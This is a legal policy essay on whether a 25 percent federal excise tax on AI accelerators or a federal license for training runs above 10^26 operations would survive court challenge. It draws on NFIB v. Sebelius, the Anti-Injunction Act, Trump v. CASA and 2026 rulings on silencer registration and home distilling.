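# AI chip excise taxes and compute-based licensing in the United States: which would survive legal challenge

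## Two ways to slow AI development, and how a court can undo them

The United States government has two broad legal ways to slow the development of advanced artificial intelligence. It can tax the specialized chips that AI companies buy, which makes every large project more expensive, or it can require developers to get a federal license before starting the largest projects. Lawmakers proposed AI taxes and approval schemes in 2026, but Congress has enacted neither. Slowing AI is openly one of supporters' several aims. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from ITIF, a Washington think tank that opposes the idea, reports that some of the largest proponents want a tax to slow AI so that workers and policymakers have time to adjust.

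Opponents would probably challenge either measure in court soon after it took effect. How it fares would depend on what the law controls, which part of the government made it, and whether a judge blocks it while the case is pending.

### Chips and operations

An accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Most accelerators are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which were originally made for video games. American companies, above all Nvidia and AMD, lead the design of these chips, according to the American Action Forum's *The GAIN AI Act in Context*. But Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, reports that the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes 90 percent of advanced chips abroad.

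An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a particular structure. In a training run, computers set those numbers by repeatedly feeding data through the model and adjusting the parameters. The total number of arithmetic operations in the run is its training computation, or "compute". Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, distinguish this total from a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. Their example is Nvidia's A100, an older accelerator rated at 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, and a run of 10^26 operations would occupy roughly 10,000 of these chips for a year. In practice it would take longer, because no cluster runs at its rated speed throughout.

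Lawyers could fight over which stages of training to include when counting computation. Developers start with one long run ("pre-training"), then do fine-tuning and make other improvements, and Heim and Koessler concede that no standard counting method exists. A recital in the European Union's AI Act counts all the stages before release. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to the total, and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. Yet they also report that the later stages can improve a model as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training computation would. Their figures date from 2024, and developers have since moved much more computation into the later stages, so the choice of which stages to count matters more than it did. If a licensing statute doesn't specify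 the stages, an agency will have to choose them, and a developer can then sue over the agency's choice.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the standard case for regulating chips and operations. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset once it is public, but a chip is a physical object. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators draws more than 25 megawatts, which makes it hard to hide. A chip's owner can keep others from using it, engineers can measure what it does, and a few companies dominate the key steps of production. Models of a given design also become more capable fairly predictably as developers use more operations to train them.

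The link between computation and risk is loose, though. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the research group LawAI, notes that computation is a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are a proxy for its risks. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so over time a fixed threshold covers fewer of the models it was meant to cover, and a threshold written into a statute stays fixed until Congress amends it.

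The usual American threshold is 10^26 operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used it to determine which developers had to report to the government, and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, used it too. The EU's threshold is 10^25. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements, four of which name thresholds. Three of those four would begin licensing or monitoring at 10^22 or 10^25 operations, and all four would prohibit training above some level between 10^24 and 10^27. A license requirement that starts at 10^26 is fairly permissive compared with those proposals.

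### The model tax and the model license

Two invented statutes make the comparison concrete. ("Model" here has the sense it has in "model law", an example for study.)

The model tax is 25 percent of an accelerator's price, due at the first U.S. sale for chips made in the United States and at the border for imported chips. The tax on a $30,000 accelerator would be $7,500. CSIS's *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States' $3 Trillion AI Buildout* cites an estimate that semiconductors make up more than half the cost of an AI server, and that GPUs account for most of that share. If accelerators were half of a server's price, the tax would raise the server's price by 12.5 percent.

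This is an excise tax, which applies to making, selling or using a particular good, rather than a duty, which a government charges on a good because it was imported. It includes collection at the border because so much of the manufacturing is abroad, and a tax on domestic sales alone would miss a company that imports chips for its own data centers. The tax also applies regardless of how the buyer uses the chip. Much of the revenue would come from chips that aren't used for training, because most AI computation goes to running finished models.

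Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, see an advantage in that bluntness because a tax puts a price on something the government can measure, without prescribing technical requirements or settling what counts as AI. They also see a political advantage, since a tax bill can pass the Senate by a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, while most other bills in practice need 60 of 100 votes.

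Gordon and Patel observe in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that a tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, while one that raises serious money probably does little to slow AI down. This economic tradeoff also matters in court, where a challenger may argue that a charge meant to stop an activity is not a tax.

The model license prohibits anyone from beginning a training run above 10^26 operations without the approval of a federal agency, which may grant it, refuse it or attach conditions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which favors a scheme of this type, predicts that it would affect only a few companies, since few can train at the frontier and those few do so once or twice a year. The tax applies to everyone who buys an accelerator, but anyone willing to pay it can carry on, whereas a developer refused a license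 cannot begin the run no matter how much money it has.

### What makes a law last

A measure's legal durability is how likely it is to stay in force during and after a challenge in court or before a trade body. It depends on the answers to three questions.

Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists, a principle known as enumerated powers. The Congressional Research Service's *The Powers of Congress* (2016) calls this an "internal limit" and illustrates it with *United States v. Lopez*, in which the Supreme Court held that Congress's power over interstate commerce did not let it ban guns near schools. The model tax would rest on the power to lay and collect taxes, and the model license on the commerce power. Federal courts can refuse to enforce a law that goes beyond the Constitution, a power known as judicial review. The Federal Judicial Center's *Judicial Review of Executive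 Orders* traces judicial review of the executive branch back to *Marbury v. Madison* in 1803.

Does some right or treaty forbid this use of the power? A tax on newspapers is still a tax, but it may violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Judges settle many such disputes by choosing a level of scrutiny, meaning how good a reason the government must have and how closely the law must fit it:

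- Under rational basis review, the law needs only a reasonable connection to a legitimate purpose, and the government usually wins.
- Under intermediate scrutiny, the law must substantially advance an important purpose.
- Under strict scrutiny, the government must show a compelling purpose and a narrowly tailored law, and it rarely can.

The level of scrutiny a court applies often decides the case. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024) explains that laws aimed at the content of speech typically get strict scrutiny and content-neutral laws get a form of intermediate scrutiny, while a law that mainly restricts non-expressive conduct may raise no First Amendment issue at all. Whether training an AI model counts as speech or conduct therefore matters a great deal to both sides. Treaty claims, by contrast, are brought by foreign governments before a trade body, usually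 arguing that a country taxes imports more heavily than similar domestic goods.

How much a measure slows AI development depends partly on whether it stays in force during litigation, which can take years. Heim and Koessler put the growth of training computation at about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, if a judge suspended a law for two years, training runs would be sixteen times as large by the time the suspension ended.

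One way for a challenger to get early relief is a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops officials from enforcing the law for now. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court largely stopped courts from extending injunctions to people who had not sued. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* counts 34 cases with nationwide injunctions in roughly the first five months of the second Trump administration. Class actions can still cover a large group. The ruling may matter little for a license that binds only a handful of developers, because all of them could join the suit.

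The other tool comes from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the statute that governs how federal agencies act. It lets a court postpone an agency's action during the case and vacate it at the end. Just Security, a legal forum, describes vacating the action as a universal remedy, meaning the agency can no longer enforce the policy against anyone. Lawyers disagree about whether the limits in *CASA* also apply to the temporary postponement. Arnold & Porter's *Challenging Federal Government Actions After Trump v. CASA* (2025) reports that one court thought they might, but that there are strong arguments from the APA's text and history that they do not. The law firm also stresses that the APA covers only "agency" action, which excludes acts of Congress.

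### Statute, rule or order

That last limit is partly why the same policy can be legally safe in one form and vulnerable to challenge in another. There are three legal forms to distinguish.

A statute is a law that both chambers of Congress pass and the president signs, or that Congress enacts by overriding a veto. An agency rule is a binding regulation that a federal department writes using power granted by an earlier statute. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) sets out the normal steps. The agency publishes a proposal, typically takes public comments for at least 30 days, answers them and publishes a final rule, which generally takes effect no sooner than 30 days later. A court may vacate the rule if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its statutory authority, violated a constitutional right or skipped a required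 procedure.

Of those four grounds, only the constitutional one works against a statute. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* calls this the greater "legal resiliency" of an act of Congress. Agencies write rules faster than Congress and with more expertise, but challengers have more ways to attack those rules. Courts also no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, and under the major questions doctrine they now require clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of vast economic or political importance.

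A presidential order is a written directive from the president, most often to the executive branch. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that an order has legal force only if the president can point to a power in the Constitution or in a statute. A later president can generally revoke it. In the leading case, from 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority for his seizure of the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Judges still look to Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, under which the president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will. The Administrative Procedure Act does not directly cover the president's own acts, so challengers usually sue the officials or agencies that carry out the order.

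The same model license would face different legal challenges depending on its form. A statute would face arguments about the commerce power and constitutional rights. An agency rule would face the same arguments about rights, the claim that no existing statute lets the agency license training runs, and challenges to any flaw in the agency's reasoning or procedure. A presidential order with no statute behind it would need support from the president's own constitutional powers, the ground on which Truman lost. Form matters even more for the model tax because the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress, so an agency or a president can impose such a charge only as far as a statute allows.

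### The grounds of attack

The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Taxing Power* (2024) lists rules that even Congress must follow when it taxes. A revenue bill must start in the House of Representatives, and an excise must be uniform throughout the country. Congress may not tax exports, so an accelerator sold directly to a foreign buyer would need an exemption. "Direct" taxes other than income taxes must be divided among the states by population, and the Supreme Court has never fully explained what makes a tax direct. The model tax follows the usual pattern of an excise because it falls on the sale or import of a chip, not on owning one.

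*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) sorts the legal risks of licensing into free speech, administrative law, and due process and equal protection. It places the last group under the Fourteenth Amendment, which binds the states, but those claims would come under the Fifth Amendment if the license were federal.

| Question | Model tax | Model license |
|---|---|---|
| Does the government have the power? | The charge is really a penalty; the bill began in the Senate; the tax is not uniform or reaches exports | The commerce power does not cover training runs; Congress gave the agency no intelligible principle to follow; the agency went beyond its statute |
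| Does a right or treaty forbid it? | The tax singles out a tool of speech; it burdens imports more than like domestic goods | The license is a prior restraint, a government bar on speech before it takes place; the approval process is unfair |
| Can a challenger suspend it during the case? | Injunction against collection; postponement of the agency rules that carry it out | Injunction for the developers who sue; postponement of the agency's rules or of a refusal |

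## NFIB v. Sebelius: when a payment counts as a tax

NFIB v. Sebelius, the leading modern case on whether a charge is a tax, concerned health insurance. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required most Americans to carry a minimum level of insurance from 2014. Anyone who went without it had to make a payment, which Congress called a "penalty", with their income tax return. Congress had never ordered people to buy health insurance. Attorneys general from several states sued in Florida to stop this "individual mandate", and more states, some individuals and a small-business group, the National Federation of Independent Business (NFIB), later joined them. The trial judge struck down the whole act. An appeals court agreed by two votes to one that Congress had no power to impose the mandate, but left the rest of the law in place.

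In June 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the mandate by five votes to four, for a reason that surprised many commentators. As the Congressional Research Service's *NFIB v. Sebelius* recounts, the lower courts had focused mainly on Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce. Chief Justice John Roberts concluded that the commerce power did not cover the mandate but the taxing power did. He was the only justice who took both positions. The four dissenters agreed with him about commerce, and the four justices who joined him on the tax would have upheld the mandate on either ground.

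### Activity and inactivity

Roberts objected that the mandate exceeded the commerce power because it regulated people who were doing nothing. He reasoned that Congress can regulate only commerce that already exists, and that a person who hasn't bought insurance isn't engaged in any. The government answered that nearly everyone needs medical care eventually, and that when uninsured patients can't pay, other people's premiums rise. Roberts replied that Congress can't control people now just because it predicts what they will do later. He also worried that Congress could use similar grounds to defend an order to buy almost anything.

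Strictly speaking, the result did not depend on this part of the opinion, because the mandate survived as a tax. But five justices reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Clause, and the Congressional Research Service notes that lower courts may still rely on it.

The model license should survive this objection because it doesn't force anyone to train an AI model. It requires developers to get permission for training runs above 10^26 operations that they already plan to do. These developers have chosen to buy or rent thousands of accelerators, usually to build a product that they will sell across the country. The Congressional Research Service sees a reasonable argument that *NFIB* changed little apart from ruling out compulsory purchases.

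A developer could argue that training is just arithmetic inside one building, and that commerce begins only when the company sells access to the finished model. The Court once drew a similar distinction, treating sugar refining in 1895 as manufacturing that came before commerce, and wages and hours in coal mines in 1936 as a matter of production. Cooter and Siegel (2012), in *Not the Power to Destroy*, explain that the Court essentially stopped enforcing limits on the commerce power after 1937 and resumed only in 1995, in a case about guns near schools. Unlike carrying a gun, a training run of this size is an economic activity, because it is a major business investment. To win, the developer would need the Court to revive a distinction it abandoned almost ninety years ago.

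A licensing statute's peripheral requirements would be more vulnerable to challenge. If Congress also required every company with 10,000 accelerators to buy liability insurance against a future training accident, even if the company had never trained a large model, it would be compelling a purchase based on predicted conduct. Roberts objected both to compelling purchases and to regulating people based on predicted conduct. The government would answer that running a data center is already commerce, a stronger argument than it had in 2012.

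### What made the payment a tax

Although the statute called the payment a "penalty," Roberts decided the constitutional question by looking at how it worked, and he found that it worked much like a tax. People paid it to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) with their annual returns, and the amount depended on income, filing status and number of dependents. People whose income was too low to require a return owed nothing. The money went into the general Treasury, and Cooter and Siegel cite a Congressional Budget Office forecast that it would raise several billion dollars a year.

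Roberts then compared the payment with a charge that the Court had rejected ninety years earlier, in *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture Co.* (1922). In 1918 the Court had struck down a federal ban on interstate commerce in goods made with child labor, so in 1919 Congress turned to a tax. The tax took 10 percent of the annual net profits of any mine that employed children under sixteen, and of any factory that employed children under fourteen or gave those aged fourteen and fifteen long hours or night work. The Drexel Furniture Company of North Carolina received a bill for $6,312.79 for employing one boy under fourteen. The Court held that the tax was really a penalty that Congress was using to control a matter that belonged to the states. Cushman's *NFIB v. Sebelius and the Transformation of the Taxing Power* traces the distinction between taxes and penalties to this decision.

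The two charges differed greatly in size. A factory owed a tenth of its annual profits whether it employed one child for a day or five hundred for a year. For many people, the insurance payment was far less than the price of insurance, so paying it instead of buying coverage could make financial sense.

Unlike the insurance payment, the child labor tax also depended on the payer's state of mind. An employer who honestly mistook a child's age owed nothing. Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote that a requirement of knowing wrongdoing, which lawyers call "scienter", is associated with penalties, not taxes.

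The Secretary of Labor's officials could inspect factories to help enforce the child labor tax when the tax authority requested it. The IRS collected the insurance payment, and Congress barred it from prosecuting people who failed to pay.

People who went without insurance and made the payment faced no further legal consequence. Roberts reasoned that a penalty is punishment for something unlawful, but Congress expected about four million people to pay rather than buy insurance and had shown no sign of regarding them as lawbreakers. He therefore read the law as offering a lawful choice between buying insurance and paying.

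In this comparison, Roberts did not mention that Congress had set detailed rules for employers on workers' ages and hours and charged those who departed from them. The Congressional Research Service calls this arguably the greatest similarity between the child labor tax and the insurance mandate. Lower courts may take Roberts's silence to mean that a regulatory design now matters less than a charge's size and how the government collects it, but the Court has not said so.

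A wish to discourage something does not by itself turn a tax into a penalty. The Congressional Research Service's primer on the taxing power describes decisions in which the Court upheld taxes on firearms dealers (1937) and marijuana (1950) and declined to search for hidden motives. Roberts also cited cigarettes, where federal and state taxes can make up more than half the retail price. A tax can also raise very little revenue, as did one the Court accepted on certain kinds of butter and cheese, which brought in $3,501. Supporters of an AI tax can therefore say openly that they want to slow AI down without making the tax invalid.

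The rationale and design of an AI tax can still weaken its legal defense. *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?* (Avi-Yonah 2025) proposes taxing AI programs according to scores for harms such as copyright infringement and defamatory errors. Avi-Yonah remarks that the ideal regulatory tax raises no revenue, because the harmful behavior stops. That makes sense as economics, but Roberts treated raising at least some revenue as the essential feature of a tax. A charge that rises with copyright infringement is also partly a charge for breaking the law.

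### Three charges on a $30,000 chip

Whether a chip tax passes this test depends on its rate and on what triggers it. The table shows three possible charges on a $30,000 accelerator and on a $300 million cluster of 10,000 of them.

| Version | Charge per chip | Charge on the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent tax on every sale or import | $7,500 | $75 million |
| 1,000 percent tax on every sale or import | $300,000 | $3 billion |
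| $7,500 per chip used, but only for training above 10^26 operations without approval | $7,500, or nothing with approval | $75 million, or nothing with approval |

The 25 percent tax is about as safe as a new tax can be. The amount owed rises in proportion to the number of chips. The tax applies regardless of what the buyer knows or intends, and someone who pays it has done nothing unlawful. Tax and customs officials would collect it as part of their ordinary work. Even Taft's opinion supports it. He wrote that if the child labor tax had been an excise on a commodity, earlier decisions might have kept the Court from inferring a prohibition from its heavy burden alone. A 25 percent tax isn't especially heavy either. It would make up a fifth of the final price of $37,500, while taxes make up more than half the price of some cigarettes.

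The outcome for the 1,000 percent tax is much harder to predict. It would raise the price of the chip elevenfold, to $330,000. The rate alone may not decide the case, because the Court has reached opposite results on two taxes that were each forty times an ordinary one, just as 1,000 percent is forty times 25 percent. In *McCray v. United States* (1904), it upheld a tax of ten cents a pound on yellow margarine when white margarine paid a quarter of a cent. In *United States v. Constantine* (1935), it struck down a $1,000 tax on dealers who sold liquor in violation of state law, when the normal tax on liquor dealers was $25. Because the $1,000 tax applied only to those who broke the law, it looked like a fine for a crime. A 1,000 percent tax on all accelerators is closer to the margarine tax, since selling a chip would remain legal.

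A challenger could still draw on *NFIB*. Roberts stressed that the insurance payment was low enough for people to choose to pay it, and he declined to say how punitive a charge must become before the taxing power no longer supports it. To draw that line, Cooter and Siegel argue that a charge is a tax if Congress could reasonably expect it to dampen an activity and raise money, and a penalty if Congress could only expect it to stop almost everyone and raise little or nothing.

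That test gives a less clear answer for very expensive goods. If the 1,000 percent tax eliminated 97.5 percent of chip sales, it would still raise as much as a 25 percent tax that had no effect on sales, because each remaining sale would bring in forty times as much. Nearly all buyers would have stopped buying, which suggests a penalty, but the Treasury would still collect substantial revenue. The commodity cases tend to support upholding such a tax, but a Court that disliked it could still find that it was a penalty.

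The charge for unapproved training looks most like the child labor tax, although it costs no more per chip than the 25 percent tax. A company would owe $75 million if a federal agency had not approved its plans, while a company with an identical cluster and approved plans would owe nothing. The amount would also depend little on the size of the violation. An unapproved run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations would cost the same $75 million as one ten times longer on the same chips, while a run of 9.9 × 10^25 would cost nothing extra. An agency outside the tax system would decide who had to pay. If training without approval were also a crime, the charge would be punishment for an unlawful act, which is how Roberts defined a penalty.

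A drafter might save this charge by making payment a lawful alternative to approval, leaving collection to the IRS, and attaching no other consequence for going without approval. The charge would then be much like the insurance payment, which also fell on people who had not done what Congress wanted. But any company willing to pay the $75 million could ignore the approval process, so the scheme would barely function as a license.

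Failing the test would not necessarily invalidate any of these charges. In *Drexel Furniture*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that the difference between a tax and a penalty may not matter where the government has the power to impose both. The Court struck down the child labor tax in that 1922 case because it believed that Congress could not regulate child labor. In 1936 it struck down a 15 percent tax on coal sales, a lower rate than the model tax, after finding that the charge was a penalty and that the commerce power did not allow the regulations it enforced.

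Congress has much more power over commerce today. Selling chips across state lines and importing them are plainly commerce, and training large models probably falls within the same power. If a court called one of these charges a penalty, the government could defend it as a fine that enforces a valid regulation. The government could not do that in *NFIB* because a majority had rejected the commerce argument.

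### Uniformity, ownership and the House

A charge that counts as a tax must also meet the Constitution's rules for taxes. Excises must be uniform throughout the United States, but this rule is less strict than it sounds. In *United States v. Ptasynski* (1983), oil producers challenged a 1980 tax on windfall profits because Congress had exempted oil from a region in the far north, mostly in Alaska. A federal judge in Wyoming struck down the entire tax, and the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It held that Congress can tax a thing wherever it is found without making each state bear an equal share of the burden.

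When Congress defines a tax in geographic terms, courts look more closely for favoritism. In United States v. Ptasynski, which upheld a tax exemption for some Alaskan oil, the Court accepted that drilling in the far north was unusually difficult. The average onshore well cost about $3.2 million in Alaska and $292,000 in Louisiana, the next most expensive state in the comparison. More than four-fifths of Alaskan oil remained taxable despite the exemption.

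The model tax applies to accelerators everywhere, so it is uniform even if a few states with large data centers bear most of the cost. An exemption for data centers in a single state would invite a lawsuit because it depends on geography, but an exemption for chips used in hospitals would not raise this problem.

The rule for "direct" taxes is much harder to satisfy. Congress has to fix a total and divide it among the states by population. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a $20 million tax on real estate in 1861, of which New York owed $2,603,918.67 and the Dakota Territory $3,241.33. For chips, this method could produce absurdly different rates from state to state. If Congress wanted to raise $10 billion, a state with a twentieth of the population would owe $500 million. The tax would be $500 per accelerator if companies there owned a million of them, but $500,000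 if they owned a thousand. Supreme Court justices made the same point about carriages in 1796, when they held that a federal carriage tax was not direct.

A yearly tax on owning accelerators could run into this rule because the Supreme Court still treats taxes on personal property as direct, but a tax on selling them should not. The majority in *Moore v. United States* (2024) described direct taxes as those on persons or property, and indirect taxes as those on activities or transactions. A sale is a transaction and importing is an activity, so the model tax is indirect.

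The taxpayers in *Moore*, Charles and Kathleen Moore, owned 13 percent of an Indian company and owed $14,729 in tax on profits it had never paid out to them. They argued that this was a tax on their shares. The Court upheld it as an income tax but deliberately left open whether Congress can tax unrealized gains. That question does not matter for a charge on selling a chip.

Congress could probably also tax the use of accelerators, such as by the hour. The Court has treated charges on a particular use of property as excises, and it later explained the old carriage tax that way. A charge on merely keeping chips in a warehouse would be riskier.

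Apart from the ban on taxing exports, the remaining rule is that revenue bills must originate in the House of Representatives. In 1915 a federal judge struck down the Cotton Futures Act because it had not, and Congress passed the same tax again in the proper order. The House usually catches such mistakes itself and returns the bill to the Senate, a practice called blue-slipping.

Once the House passes a tax bill, the Senate can change nearly all of it. In 1982, the Senate took a House bill that would have reduced revenue by almost $1 billion over five years, deleted everything but the enacting clause, and added provisions to raise about $100 billion over three years. Taxpayers sued, and several courts upheld the law.

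The rule that revenue bills must start in the House also has an exception for a bill that creates a particular program and raises money for it rather than for the government generally. If Congress reserved the chip tax for retraining workers, sponsors might argue that the bill could start in the Senate. Starting it in the House would remove the legal risk, so they would gain little by testing that argument.

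### Pay first or sue first

The Anti-Injunction Act can keep even a constitutionally weak tax in force for years. It forbids lawsuits meant to stop the government from assessing or collecting a tax (Willamette Law Online, *CIC Services, LLC v. IRS*, 2021). A taxpayer generally has to pay, ask for a refund and sue if the IRS refuses. Under the model tax, a company importing 10,000 accelerators would have to pay $75 million before a judge considered whether the tax was constitutional.

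Drexel Furniture, opponents of the Alaskan oil tax and the Moores all brought refund suits. The child labor tax was in force for more than three years, from February 1919 until the Supreme Court struck it down in May 1922. The Court did not decide the Moores' challenge to a 2017 tax until June 2024. A chip company that won such a case might recover its money with interest, but the tax would have affected its buying decisions in the meantime.

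SCOTUSblog's *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* records the Court's holding that the Anti-Injunction Act's pay-first rule did not bar the suit, even though the mandate had not yet taken effect. Congress had called the payment a "penalty" while calling other charges in the same law "taxes", and the Court followed that label when deciding whether the Act, itself a statute, covered the payment. Congress's label does not control the Constitution's meaning, so the same payment was still a tax under the taxing power. A drafter who wants the pay-first rule to protect a chip tax should therefore label it a "tax" in the statute.

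*CIC Services v. IRS* (2021) shows how far that protection extends. The IRS had ordered taxpayers and their advisers to report certain suspected tax shelters, and anyone who failed to report faced tax penalties and possible criminal punishment. The Court unanimously let a company challenge the order without first violating it. Otherwise, the company would have had to commit a crime, pay the penalty and sue for a refund, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2021).

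The justices were careful not to allow early challenges to ordinary taxes. Justice Elena Kagan explained that the Anti-Injunction Act always bars an advance challenge to a tax on lawful activity, such as selling stock (Courthouse News, 2021). Justice Brett Kavanaugh added that suits against regulatory taxes are also "ordinarily" barred, so the government does not lose this protection merely because it wants a tax to change behavior. A chip seller therefore couldn't avoid having to pay the tax before suing by citing speeches about slowing AI. It might, however, be able to bring an early challenge to a registration or reporting duty that came with the tax.

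Whether a developer could challenge the charge on unapproved training before paying it would depend on the statute's wording. If Congress made approval a separate legal duty and punished violations as crimes, the developer could probably sue immediately, as CIC Services did. If the only consequence were a payment that Congress called a tax, the charge would be more likely to qualify as one, and the developer would probably have to train, pay and then seek a refund.

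The model license has no comparable protection, so a developer with a definite plan for a large run could challenge the requirement before the government enforced it, without first breaking the law. The developer would ask for a preliminary injunction. The judge would consider whether it was likely to win, whether waiting would cause harm that a later judgment could not repair, and how an injunction would affect the government and the public. A refund can usually repair the harm from a tax, but it is harder to repair the loss of a year in which a developer could not train its next model while rivals sold theirs. The government would reply that allowing a dangerous run could do lasting harm too.

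An early victory would have limited reach because *Trump v. CASA* (2025) largely ended nationwide injunctions. The Supreme Court held that an injunction should go no further than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief.

If one AI developer won an injunction against the license requirement, the government could therefore keep enforcing it against the others until they sued too. The decision matters less for the model tax, because the Anti-Injunction Act would normally prevent a judge from blocking collection even for one company.

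## The 2026 firearms and home-distilling rulings: how much regulation a tax can carry

Congress can put a 25 percent excise on accelerators with little constitutional risk. But a government trying to slow AI would probably also want to know where the chips are and who is training large models on them, and it might want to control who can buy them. It could attach such rules to the tax. Two federal rulings from 2026, on gun silencers and homemade whiskey, addressed how much regulation Congress can attach to a tax. The government lost both cases, and the Supreme Court has agreed to review the one on whiskey.

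### A registry without a tax

Congress passed the National Firearms Act in 1934 in response to the gang violence of Prohibition. It doubted that it could directly regulate gun sales within a single state, so it taxed them. Anyone who made or transferred a machine gun, a silencer, or a short-barreled rifle or shotgun owed $200, roughly $5,000 in today's money.

Other duties came with the tax. Under the current rules, a buyer must give the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) fingerprints and a photograph, and send a copy of the application to the local police chief. The buyer can't receive the weapon until ATF approves the transfer, which can take weeks. ATF also keeps a national registry of the weapons and their owners. Violations carry up to ten years in prison.

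In *Sonzinsky v. United States* (1937), a gun dealer challenged the act's separate annual tax on dealers. The Supreme Court upheld the tax and called its registration rules "obviously supportable as in aid of a revenue purpose". Lower courts applied the same reasoning to registering the weapons themselves. In 1971 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, explained that registering a gun helps the government collect the tax the next time the gun changes hands.

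In July 2025 Congress cut the $200 tax to zero, effective January 1, 2026, for silencers, short-barreled rifles and shotguns, and a miscellaneous group that includes pen guns. It kept the tax on machine guns and "destructive devices" and left the registration rules in place for all of these weapons. Gun owners, manufacturers, gun-rights groups and fifteen states sued, some of them on the day the president signed the law.

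On August 5, 2026, Judge James Wesley Hendrix of the Northern District of Texas ruled for the plaintiffs in *Silencer Shop Foundation v. ATF*. He started from the principle in *NFIB* that a tax must raise at least some revenue. He reasoned that the registration duties had been valid because they helped collect the $200 tax, and most of these weapons no longer owed any tax. He did not decide whether the rules also violated the Second Amendment, so a chip company could use his reasoning.

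The government answered that the registry still helped it enforce the annual tax on gun businesses, which Congress had not changed. Importers and manufacturers pay $1,000 a year, and dealers pay $500. A person who repeatedly transfers silencers may be an unregistered dealer, and ATF said transfer applications help it find such people.

Hendrix noted that the annual tax has its own registration system, and he checked ATF's claim against the agency's own figures. In 2025 ATF rejected 691 applications over problems with the annual tax, equal to about 0.03 percent of the 2,195,034 weapons that changed hands that year. Manufacturers already subject to the annual tax made 87.5 percent of the silencers produced from 2016 to 2020, so most of the paperwork concerned weapons whose makers the government already knew.

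The government also relied on the Necessary and Proper Clause, which lets Congress pass laws to carry out its listed powers. Since *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), courts have asked whether such a law is "plainly adapted" to one of those powers. Hendrix thought the connection to the taxing power was too weak, and he worried about what else the government's argument could justify. Borrowing an example from the plaintiffs, he asked whether Congress could tax grocers $1 a year and then demand fingerprints from everyone who wanted to possess broccoli, to make sure they were not evading the tax.

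The 0.03 percent figure is less decisive than Hendrix suggests, because a registry can deter tax evasion without catching many people. The broccoli example is harder to answer, since a duty on millions of people needs a better justification than that it occasionally helps collect a tax most of them don't owe.

### Who the ruling covers

Because of *Trump v. CASA*, Hendrix limited his injunction to the plaintiffs and people closely connected with them. It protects the fifteen states and their agencies, and the members of the gun-rights groups. It also protects customers of the companies involved, but only when they deal with those companies. Members of Congress who welcomed the ruling complained in a letter that ATF would have to treat neighbors differently depending on where they shopped or which group they had joined (Office of Senator Daines, 2026).

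Hendrix delayed his order for seven days so that the government could ask a higher court to suspend it. The Justice Department let that deadline pass (Lickenbrock, 2026, *Trump DOJ Allows Lapse in NFA Enforcement*). It had 60 days to appeal, and *Not Seeking 'Revenge,’ DOJ Lets Current Over the Counter Suppressor Sales* (Krebs, 2026) reported on October 5 that it was not appealing. Four days later, ATF stopped enforcing specified registration and approval requirements nationwide (The Dispute Index, 2026, *Was ATF right to stop enforcing registration requirements for silencers*).

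A trial judge's opinion does not bind other judges, and this one will not become circuit precedent without an appeal. *Part of a key firearms law lapsed following a federal court decision* (Diaz, 2026) reports that similar cases were pending in Missouri and Kentucky in August and that the department was defending the act in both. The registration rules also remain in the statute, so a later attorney general could resume enforcing them against anyone the injunction doesn't protect.

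*CASA* stopped the judge from suspending the rules nationwide, but the administration then did so itself. Either the model tax or the model license could collapse in the same way after one loss in a trial court, if the president in office at the time did not want to defend it.

### The ban on home distilling

In *McNutt v. U.S. Department of Justice*, four hobbyists and the Hobby Distillers Association challenged the federal ban on home distilling. Congress has taxed distilled spirits, with interruptions, since 1791, and since the 1860s it has also banned distilling them in a home or in a connected shed or yard. Violators face up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Federal officials had sent one of the hobbyists, Scott McNutt, a warning letter in 2014 after coming to suspect that he had bought a still.

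Congress adopted the home-distilling ban because people were cheating on the tax. In 1867 a House committee estimated that at least seven-eighths of all spirits went untaxed, and inspectors had trouble finding small stills in attics and cellars. The government argued that distillers can hide a still, or the strength of what it makes, more easily at home.

On April 10, 2026, the Fifth Circuit ruled against the federal ban on home distilling. Its opinion is appended to the Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asks the Supreme Court to review the case. Judge Edith Jones wrote that a tax leaves people free to do something as long as they pay, whereas the hobbyists could not distill at home at any price. She called the ban an "anti-revenue provision" because spirits are taxed as soon as they exist, and the ban keeps them from being made.

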